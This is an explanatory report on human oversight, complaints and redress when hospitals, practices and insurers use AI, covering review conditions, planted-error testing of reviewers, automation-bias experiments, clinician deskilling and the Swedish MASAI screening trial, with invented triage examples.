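# Human oversight, complaints and redress for AI in health services

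## What do oversight, complaint and redress mean when health services use AI?

Hospitals, general practices and health insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, score patients' risks, sort referrals, write up consultations, answer questions and review requests for coverage. Under the definition in NHS Resolution's *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, which comes from the OECD, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. (NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the National Health Service, the NHS, in England.)

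Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can question, override or stop it. A complaint is a patient's expression of dissatisfaction that an organisation must answer. Redress is anything that puts a harm right, such as an explanation, an apology, corrective care, a changed decision, money or a change to the system itself.

### Where AI enters care

Most of the AI products that US regulators have cleared read medical images. The software marks a suspected bleed, fracture or tumour on a scan, or moves the scan up the radiologist's list. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025, 331 of them in that year. Radiology made up 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. They point out that authorised devices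 have not necessarily been adopted. On adoption in Europe, WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor’s AI safe?* (2025) reports that 32 of 50 countries use AI-assisted diagnostics. In the European Union, the share is 74%, according to UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*. Both figures count countries, so a country with AI in a few hospitals counts as much as one with AI in all of them.

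A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, return to hospital or miss an appointment. The US government's health-IT office, ONC, found that 71% of US acute hospitals had predictive AI of this kind in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Among hospitals that belonged to a larger group, 86% used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The most common use was predicting the course of inpatients' illness, but use in billing grew fastest, from 36% to 61% of the hospitals with predictive AI.

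Referral triage software proposes how urgently a patient should be seen, and by whom. One prototype, DAISY, is on trial in the emergency department at Scarborough Hospital in England. *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The patient enters symptoms and medical history on a tablet while connected devices measure temperature, blood pressure and other vital signs. DAISY then suggests possible conditions, further tests and a department, and a practitioner approves, amends or rejects these suggestions.

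Note-writing tools, often called ambient AI, capture the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the record for the clinician to check. By June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic records, had adopted one, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). That figure may be too high, because a hospital counted as an adopter if its parent health system had a tool or was still installing one. It also excludes the 58% of US hospitals that do not use Epic.

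Half of the countries in the WHO/Europe survey have introduced chatbots for patients. People also use AI on their own, and KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults used it for physical health questions. If someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about a rash, no clinic has to answer a complaint about the reply.

Insurers use AI in prior authorisation, the approval of a treatment before a patient receives it. The association of US state insurance regulators, NAIC (2025), surveyed 93 health insurers and found that 84% used AI or machine learning in some part of their business. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reports that 52 companies named approving prior authorisation requests under individual plans as a use, and only 9 named denying them. The 52 companies are 68% of those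 that sell such plans, but this share includes insurers still exploring the idea, according to Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Prior authorisation had the lowest rate of AI in production, 29%, of the ten business areas in the survey. The regulators also counted some fairly simple statistical models as AI.

Individual doctors have taken up AI quickly, at least in the United States. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, mostly to summarise research and document care. In the United Kingdom, 28% of general practitioners (GPs) said in a 2025 survey that they used AI, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025).

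### In, on and over the loop

NHS Resolution places AI systems on a range from assistive tools, which support a clinician who makes the decision, to autonomous ones, which make recommendations or decisions without direct human oversight. For systems in between, the practical question is what a person reviews and when.

With a human in the loop, a person reviews each output before it takes effect. When the human is on the loop, the system acts first, and staff monitor it and step in on exceptions. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, this means that staff take up cases that meet preset criteria for uncertainty and check selected actions shortly afterwards. People over the loop set the system's goals and limits and need not look at individual cases. Some hospitals begin with a silent deployment, where the tool runs on real patients but nobody giving care sees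 its output.

Writers use these terms differently. *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation* describes the human on the loop as someone who monitors performance and can intervene when performance crosses a threshold. The systematic review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* treats this monitoring as optional, so a hospital using its definition could truthfully report having a human on the loop even if nobody monitored the system that month.

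One system is moving along the range in a pilot in the US state of Utah, where AI from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. People set those limits over the loop. Physicians are in the loop at first, because they review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. After that, the system sends renewals in the class straight to the pharmacy and refers uncertain cases to a physician.

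TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Once renewals for a class of medicine become autonomous, no physician will review such cases before the prescription reaches the pharmacy unless the system flags them.

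A single label therefore does not adequately describe who is in charge. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting separately who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable. Even complete answers do not show whether the reviewer has the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to change the outcome, which meaningful oversight requires.

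### Who can see and change what

The manufacturer (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act) develops the system and puts it on the market. It knows how it trained and tested the model, and it can change the model for every customer at once. It learns what happens to patients afterwards only through the data and reports that customers send back.

The deployer is the hospital, clinic or insurer that uses the system. It chooses the tool, decides who reviews the output and can switch the tool off. It is also best placed to compare many outputs with patients' outcomes. NHS Resolution advises NHS organisations to record which tools and versions were in use at a given time, and how staff considered the outputs. ONC found that 74% of US hospitals with predictive AI tested at least some of their models for bias, but only 57% tested all or most of them. Half of these hospitals had also built their own models,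 which makes them both manufacturer and deployer of those models.

A clinician sees both the output and the patient, and can reject the output for that patient. But clinicians can rarely change the model, and one clinician may see too few cases to notice a pattern of errors. Patients know their own symptoms and are often the first to learn that something has gone wrong, but they may not know that AI was involved. A regulator can restrict a product or order its withdrawal, but depends heavily on what manufacturers and deployers report. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device.

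The scheme fails when a deployer does not know that it is one, because a practice cannot monitor a tool that it does not know is in use, or explain it to a patient who complains. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 11% of GPs in the British survey used only tools that they had obtained independently, and another 4% used both such tools and ones from their practice.

### Kinds of harm

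Algorithmic harm is injury, denied or delayed care, discrimination or loss of dignity to which an AI system's output contributed, whether or not the system malfunctioned. Townsend and colleagues use the term "sociotechnical harm" for physical, psychological, social and cultural damage, including damage from a system that works as its makers intended. Their example is a triage robot that does not recognise that a patient is hard of hearing or speaks with an accent. They questioned 20 people in the United Kingdom, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. All 20 had concerns about harm of this kind, including poorer standards of care, discrimination, and exclusion through language or cost. The researchers chose participants for their range of views, so the study indicates what people fear but cannot show how often it happens.

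The most important difference for oversight and redress is between an injury to one patient and a small disadvantage spread over many. If software misses a bleed on a brain scan, there is a patient, a date and an image that a second radiologist can examine. When the harm is spread over many patients, there is no single case like this to examine. KFF describes a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help managing their care. It used past spending to measure need. Because less had historically been spent on Black patients with comparable conditions, the algorithm gave them the same scores as White patients who were less sick. Patients could not have discovered this from their own records, because it was only visible when whole groups were compared.

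The choice of what a model predicts can also make care fairer. In another study that KFF cites, researchers trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported. The model accounted for far more of the racial disparity in pain than the standard grading did, and could give patients whom that grading had overlooked access to knee surgery.

NHS Resolution warns that harm from some AI devices may also take several years to become apparent, and that current product liability law may not cover harm that emerges so late.

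### Four routes after something goes wrong

Patients and staff have several ways to raise a problem, and people often run them together. The main differences are these:

| Route | Who starts it | Who answers | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The patient, or someone acting for the patient | The organisation that gave the care or made the decision | Explanation, apology, corrective care, a change in practice |
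| Incident report | Usually staff, the deployer or the manufacturer | A safety body, which need not reply to the patient | Investigation, a warning to other users, correction of the product |
| Appeal | The patient, or a clinician on the patient's behalf | The body that made the decision, or an outside reviewer | A new decision |
| Legal claim | The injured patient or the family | The treating organisation or the manufacturer, and in the end a court | Mainly money |

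An appeal suits a refusal of coverage, because the decision can be made again, but it doesn't help a patient whose tumour the software missed a year ago. An incident report may lead the manufacturer to correct a fault in every hospital that uses the product, but the patient whose case exposed the fault may hear nothing. In a legal claim, the patient has to choose whom to pursue, and NHS Resolution thinks claims over AI are far more likely to be brought against the treating NHS organisation than against the developer. The legal position is often even less settled elsewhere in Europe. Only 8% of the countries in the WHO/Europe survey have liability standards for AI in health.

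### A referral ranked as non-urgent

An invented case shows how the safeguards depend on each other. A GP refers a 58-year-old man who has been hoarse for seven weeks. The hospital's triage software ranks the referral as non-urgent because the GP wrote "change in voice", a phrase that rarely appeared in the urgent letters the manufacturer used to train the model. A nurse reviews that day's 120 rankings on a screen that shows the rank but not the letter, and approves them all. Four months later, a surgeon finds a cancer of the larynx that would have been smaller and easier to treat at an earlier appointment.

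Human oversight existed on paper and should have prevented the harm. It might have done so if the nurse had had the letter in view and the time to read it. The next chance to catch the error is a complaint from the patient. Many harmed patients never complain. This man does, but he complains about the wait because nobody has told him about the software. The hospital can apologise for its long waiting list and close the file. Alternatively, its complaints officer can ask why the referral was ranked where it was, search for other letters with the same wording and find eleven more people still waiting, none of whom has complained or has any reason to.

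Redress for the man means an honest explanation, treatment and perhaps compensation. For the eleven it means an appointment this week, and for later patients it means a corrected model and a screen that shows the letter. If the hospital pays the man but changes nothing else, the next letter that mentions a "change in voice" will also go to the bottom of the list. All of this redress depends on records. If the hospital kept no log of the ranking and the nurse's approval, the complaints officer can't trace what happened. But without the complaint, the log would show only that a nurse agreed with the software 120 times in a day, which could be mistaken for evidence that the software works.

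## What makes human oversight meaningful?

The nurse in that invented case had to review 120 rankings but could not see the letters behind them. According to BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Several groups of researchers have tried to identify what these reviewers need to protect patients.

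### Four conditions, and how to tell that one is missing

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out four conditions for meaningful oversight in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) calls them epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

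Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reached a similar list from philosophy. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
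- Self-control: the person can decide on that action and carry it through, which someone exhausted or numbed by boredom may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

On one view, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions.

The two lists overlap considerably. Knowledge corresponds to epistemic access, and the medical list splits causal power into authority (permission to act) and the ability to intervene (the means). The philosophical account does not list time separately because Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines the other conditions. The medical list has no direct counterpart to fitting intentions. A hospital could supply training, time, authority and a working override button, and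 still assign oversight to someone whose bonus depends on speed. The medical list is easier for an employer to act on, but it leaves out failures like this one, which the philosophical list covers.

There are signs when any of these conditions is missing. Reviewers lack knowledge if they can't say what the tool predicts, which patients it handles badly or what information a ranking used. One test is to give them past outputs, half of them wrong, with the usual screen and no time limit. If they can't tell the correct outputs from the wrong ones, giving them more time for reviews won't help. Reviewers don't need perfect knowledge, but Sterz and colleagues point out that people can recognise some risks only if they have the relevant social or cultural knowledge.

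A health service can check whether reviewers have enough time by dividing the length of a shift by the number of cases and comparing the result with how long a careful reading takes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published a self-assessment list for those institutions, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It includes a maximum workload for each shift and a rule that reviewers do no other task while they review. The list isn't specific to health, but much of it would suit a hospital.

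Reviewers lack authority when they need permission to depart from the AI's output, or when a senior colleague routinely reinstates that output. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority to correct one output from the authority to get a recurring fault fixed. A nurse might correct the same kind of ranking every day for a year and have no way to get the model changed. One remedy in the EDPS checklist is "stop-the-line" authority, which lets reviewers halt the whole system when they suspect a general fault, without fear of reprisal.

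Reviewers can't intervene when they have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an action that colleagues ignore by default. In a hospital, a nurse might change a patient's rank after the booking system has already sent the appointment letter. Staff can detect this by checking whether patients' appointments moved after a sample of overrides.

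Failures of self-control and intention are harder to see. If a reviewer gets worse at detecting errors towards the end of a shift, they are probably tired. If overrides become rarer as the deadline for a waiting-list target approaches, the reviewer may have a role conflict, because they have to both meet the target and check the tool that helps to meet it.

Atiku and colleagues think one failed condition is enough to stop review from working, provided that it keeps the reviewer from detecting, correcting or escalating a problem. For example, links to source records are no use to a reviewer without time to open them. They also caution that neither an AI error nor a complaint about workload is enough on its own to show that review has failed. Their evidence comes from 64 public Reddit threads, only seven of them about AI in documentation and communication, and they present the idea as a proposition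 for others to test.

### Oversight away from the bedside

The conditions a reviewer works under depend on decisions other people made earlier. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a US professional society for specialists in health data and computing, therefore proposes oversight throughout a system's life. Its *Proposed Policy Positions* describe four "loops" for tools that support clinical decisions. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help shape and refine the tool. In the clinical loop, someone accepts, changes or overrides the output at the moment of care. In the governance loop, an organisation decides which tools to deploy, where, and on what evidence. In the learning loop, people monitor accuracy and fairness after deployment, manage updates and take responsibility for the model when it changes.

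These loops are kinds of work, whereas "in", "on" and "over" the loop describe where a person stands in relation to a decision. In the hoarse patient's case, all four went wrong. The designers left the letter off the screen, and the hospital bought a model without checking how it handled unusual wording. The nurse approved everything, and nobody compared the rankings with later diagnoses. Better training for the nurse would have dealt with only one of these faults.

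AMIA's minimum requirements for proper oversight also include information about the training data, a clear statement of intended use and limits, labelling like that on medicines, clinical validation, monitoring after deployment, and explanations that people review. None of them concerns the reviewer's time. AMIA writes that "clinician checks output" is not enough, but also that tools with a clinician in the loop are generally seen as lower risk than autonomous ones. If regulators act only on the second point, a manufacturer can get lighter scrutiny by adding a reviewer who doesn't have time to check the output.

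*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight by how quickly people act and what information they act on. Its example is a tool that looks for bleeding on head scans. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the tool's report for one patient. In systemic oversight, staff look at results over days or weeks, and may retrain the model or change how people use it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, such as a compliance officer who uses patient reports to demand retraining.

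Oversight can also be judged by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This test is stricter than a list of conditions such as adequate staffing, because a reviewer can meet every condition and still miss the errors that matter. It is also harder to apply, because a hospital can check staffing the same day, while harm may take months to appear. In practice, the conditions are useful for designing a review process, and measured results are useful for deciding whether to trust it.

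The law professor W. Nicholson Price II wants to move some of the work of oversight away from the individual clinician. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) distinguishes central governance, such as review by the FDA or national accreditation laboratories, from local checks by a hospital and from the judgement of the clinician in the room. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price argues that the present system relies too heavily on the individual clinician.

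### A thousand referrals a day

In another invented example, a hospital's triage tool ranks 1,000 referrals a day and gets 30 of them (3%) wrong. A clinician needs two minutes to read a letter and judge whether the rank is right, so reviewing every referral takes about 33 hours. The hospital has one reviewer, who works eight hours a day and so has about 29 seconds for each referral, even without breaks or interruptions.

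The number of errors that survive depends on the detection rate, meaning the share of wrong rankings that the reviewer notices and corrects:

| Detection rate | Errors caught per day | Errors surviving per day | Errors surviving in 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 7,500 |
| 20% | 6 | 24 | 6,000 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 3,750 |
| 80% | 24 | 6 | 1,500 |
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 750 |

The hospital can't tell from its approvals which row it is in. The log contains the same 1,000 approvals, 970 of them correct, whether the reviewer approves everything unread or reads every letter carefully but misses all 30 errors. A count of overrides adds little. Fifteen overrides could mean that the reviewer caught half of the errors, or changed 15 correct rankings and caught none.

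The hospital could instead pay for the full 33 hours of review, which would take a little over four full-time reviewers and in practice at least five. Or it could ask one reviewer to read fewer letters properly. At two minutes each, one person can read 240. If the hospital picks those letters at random, they will contain about seven of the 30 errors, so about 23 will remain even if the reviewer catches every error in the letters they read.

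A reviewer can catch far more errors if the letters are chosen well. Suppose the tool flags the 240 letters with the most uncertain results, and these contain 20 of the errors. A reviewer who detects 80% of these errors will catch 16. Sterz and colleagues describe a method of this kind, in which the tool produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, it stands, and if it has several, a person decides. This approach misses errors the tool makes with high confidence, because nobody reads those letters.

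A small study of another task suggests that people dislike exhaustive checking too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. Wrong exam marks are less serious than missed cancers, and the study focused more on how the work felt than on how many errors people caught. Still, reviewers who find the work frustrating may not stay attentive for eight hours.

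### What a hospital can measure

The most direct way to learn the detection rate is to plant errors. Staff put a known number of wrong rankings into the queue and count how many the reviewer corrects. EDPS includes such exercises in its checklist, with the reviewer's accuracy and speed recorded each time, on condition that they don't affect any real person. *Human review*, a guide from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing people both with incorrect advice and with the AI's recommendation withheld. The second test shows whether a reviewer can still judge a case unaided.

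A handful of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If the reviewer finds 10 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 30% and 70%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones. Errors that are too easy to spot, such as a child's referral in the queue for a prostate clinic, will make the reviewer's detection rate look higher than it is.

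Planting errors only tests for mistakes that somebody has already thought of. To find others, a second clinician can re-read a random sample of real cases without seeing either the rank or the reviewer's decision. EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate and says the sample should contain different kinds of outcome. In the invented hospital, 10% is 100 referrals a day. Re-reading them takes another three hours and 20 minutes, and about three of them will contain an error by the tool. After a month, the hospital would have about 60 errors to study.

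The second clinician can also sort overrides into correct and incorrect ones. Incorrect overrides are easy to forget, but there are far more correct rankings to spoil than wrong ones to repair. If the reviewer catches a share *d* of the 30 errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of the 970 correct rankings, the number of errors after review is:

30 × (1 − *d*) + 970 × *f*

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct rankings. Fifteen of the original errors remain and the reviewer adds about 19, so the total rises from 30 to 34. At this detection rate, review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 1.5% of the correct rankings. This count treats all errors alike, which is often wrong in medicine. A cancer patient who is seen too late may die, which is far worse than using an appointment to see a healthy patient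 too early. A hospital may reasonably accept many needless upgrades to catch one cancer, but it should know how many its reviewers make.

This problem grows as the tools improve. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. A hospital therefore can't assume that every override is an improvement. But these tasks resemble licensing exams and leave out much of clinical practice, so the finding doesn't show that a hospital should remove its reviewers.

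Time per case is easy to measure because most software already records it. A very short time is good evidence that no real review took place, because a reviewer cannot read a two-page letter in four seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of a real review, since the reviewer may have been doing something else, such as talking on the phone.

The extra work of overriding is also worth measuring. If approving takes one click but overriding requires a written reason and takes 90 seconds longer, correcting all 30 errors takes the reviewer an extra 45 minutes. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand when they can't think of a good explanation. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance.

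The ICO asks organisations to log every override with the reasons for it, which helps find faults but makes overriding the AI more work. Hospitals could reduce the imbalance by also asking for a short reason for a random sample of approvals. They can then compare override rates before and after a change in the paperwork. If overrides fall sharply and staff miss planted errors more often, the paperwork is probably the cause.

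### Can better conditions repair review?

Some critics think that improving the reviewer's conditions does not address the main problem. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reproduces the summary of a June 2026 *Lancet* Viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that human-in-the-loop oversight in health care is largely symbolic. Their reasons are that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, that oversight which assumes a single neutral reviewer fails to catch harms to people facing several overlapping kinds of disadvantage, and that clinicians work under constraints that keep them from seriously questioning the output.

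The point about constraints applies to the invented hospital, where one person has 29 seconds per case, and it is the problem that better conditions could most plausibly fix. Five reviewers who have the letters in front of them and the power to change a booking should catch more errors than one reviewer who has neither, and the hospital could test this by planting errors. More spending does not guarantee this result, because clinicians may defer to the output even when they have other evidence against it (automation bias), and Sterz and colleagues report that training and confidence scores have helped inconsistently.

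Giving reviewers more time per case will not, however, reveal a pattern of harm to a group. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients need an interpreter, and that the tool gets 6% of their referrals wrong but only 2.7% of everyone else's. The total is still about 30 errors a day, six of them affecting patients who need an interpreter. With five reviewers, each will see about one of those six a day and have no particular reason to connect it with the previous day's.

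Someone who compares the groups over 20 working days will find about 120 errors among 2,000 patients (6%) and 480 among 18,000 (about 2.7%), which is a clear difference. But this comparison works only if the hospital has recorded who needs an interpreter and has checked enough rankings against an independent judgement. For a smaller group, such as women over 75 who need an interpreter, collecting enough cases may take many months.

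Even an unhurried and well-informed reviewer can share the mistaken assumption built into a tool. For example, one US algorithm used past spending to measure need, so a reviewer who checked a patient's score against the patient's spending would have found nothing wrong.

Abulibdeh and colleagues are therefore right that reviewing one case at a time won't reliably find group harms. Their criticism is weaker against oversight that includes systemic monitoring or AMIA's learning loop, because people doing that work compare groups. The npj commentary doesn't rely solely on individuals either. In Duke Health's summary, it calls on hospitals to design oversight into the clinical, organisational and technical environment, from procurement until the system is withdrawn. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should have the power to stop a system and who should pay when it does harm.

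One of three proposals by Abulibdeh and colleagues is "co-reasoning", in which AI is one contributor to a clinical discussion. This could help clinicians to keep their own judgement. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to reduce the AI's influence on them, although they accept the system less. But discussing a case takes longer than approving an AI's output, so co-reasoning suits a difficult diagnosis better than a queue of 1,000 letters.

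They also propose community-owned governance with authority to suspend harmful systems. A community board might recognise harms that the hospital's own staff overlook, and it would have less reason to defend a tool that the hospital has paid for. Besides the power to stop the tool, the board would need epistemic access by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, which here means error rates for each group and someone who can interpret them. The hospital would need a plan for the day of the suspension, when staff would have to go back to sorting 1,000 referrals by hand. The ICO's guide lists a fallback of this kind as an option.

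Their last proposal is to shift liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, which would address the problem of incentives. The invented hospital saves at least four salaries by employing one reviewer instead of five, and if that reviewer is blamed for missed errors, the hospital has little financial reason to hire more. The philosophical account also supports the proposal, because a reviewer with 29 seconds and no letter lacks epistemic access and so is not morally responsible for the errors they miss.

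In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash than participants who had one. The result is about how people see their responsibility, and doesn't show that changing liability would make patients safer.

Neither side has much direct evidence for its remedies. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue from social and political theory, Sterz and colleagues from a definition, and AMIA's positions are proposals. A reasonable way to decide between them in a particular hospital is to ask for results. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) say that anyone told that a system has a human in the loop should ask what effect the human has and what work has been done to show it. If the hospital can't answer, they suspect the phrase is there to make the system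 look good. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* asks institutions to specify who reviews, when, with what information and authority, and how they record it. A hospital that has written this down can test the arrangement with planted errors and group comparisons, and change it if the results are poor.

Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries care for very large numbers of patients, so oversight that needs someone always available is unrealistic there and may even add risk. The EDPS says that nobody should put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, until its designers have dealt with the risk. A clinic that can neither staff the review nor show that the tool is safe without it would do better not to use the tool for that task.

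## Does a clinician's review make AI-assisted care safer?

In controlled planted-error tests, researchers have given clinicians deliberately incorrect AI advice and measured how often the clinicians followed it.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but still rated only 45.5% of those images correctly,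 compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right. These results don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without AI.

A common proposal is to show reviewers the reasons for an output. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Seeing a standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

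The researchers also made deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians could have noticed the problem from the explanations, which highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis. The results suggest that if one prediction in five came from a biased model and the rest from the standard one, the losses in accuracy would roughly cancel out the gains.

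Language models raise the same problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% chose to, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

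Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with altered recommendations, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. Their training didn't make them immune to flawed advice. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial can't show whether it did because every participant had the training.

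In all three experiments, wrong advice was much more common than it would be with a tool that a hospital had tested properly. This exaggerates the total harm, since a tool that is wrong in 3% of cases gives clinicians fewer chances to follow wrong advice. But it may also make reviewers look more alert than they would be in practice. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to the normal workload of a clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when they read the same images in a set where half of the women had cancer. The study didn't test AI errors, but a good tool's errors are also rare, and reviewers may miss them for the same reason.

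### Evidence from real patients

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what months of working with AI do to a clinician's own ability, which written cases can't show. The study took place at four Polish centres for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Doctors then used it for some patients and not for others.

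*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

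One explanation for the fall in detection is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to look for adenomas. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed at the same time. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. If the software works at all, lost skill alone doesn't easily explain that figure, and differences in patients or workload may account for part of the fall. The study also covers only a few months, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts or leads to more cancers.

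Loss of skill would matter even if the software never failed completely, because a doctor who is out of practice at finding growths is less likely to notice when the software misses one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long-term use of AI wears away the skills needed to supervise it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over in an emergency. Much of their evidence comes from programming and writing, so it makes the Polish result more plausible without confirming it.

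The strongest evidence that a health service can safely reduce human review comes from breast screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If that figure counts individual readings, nearly nine in ten women in the AI group had one human reader instead of two.

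The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. Some of these are cancers the radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 82 cancers against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI screening as no worse if the upper end of this range was below 1.20, and the result narrowly met that test. Lund University presents the result as fewer missed cancers, which may be true, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

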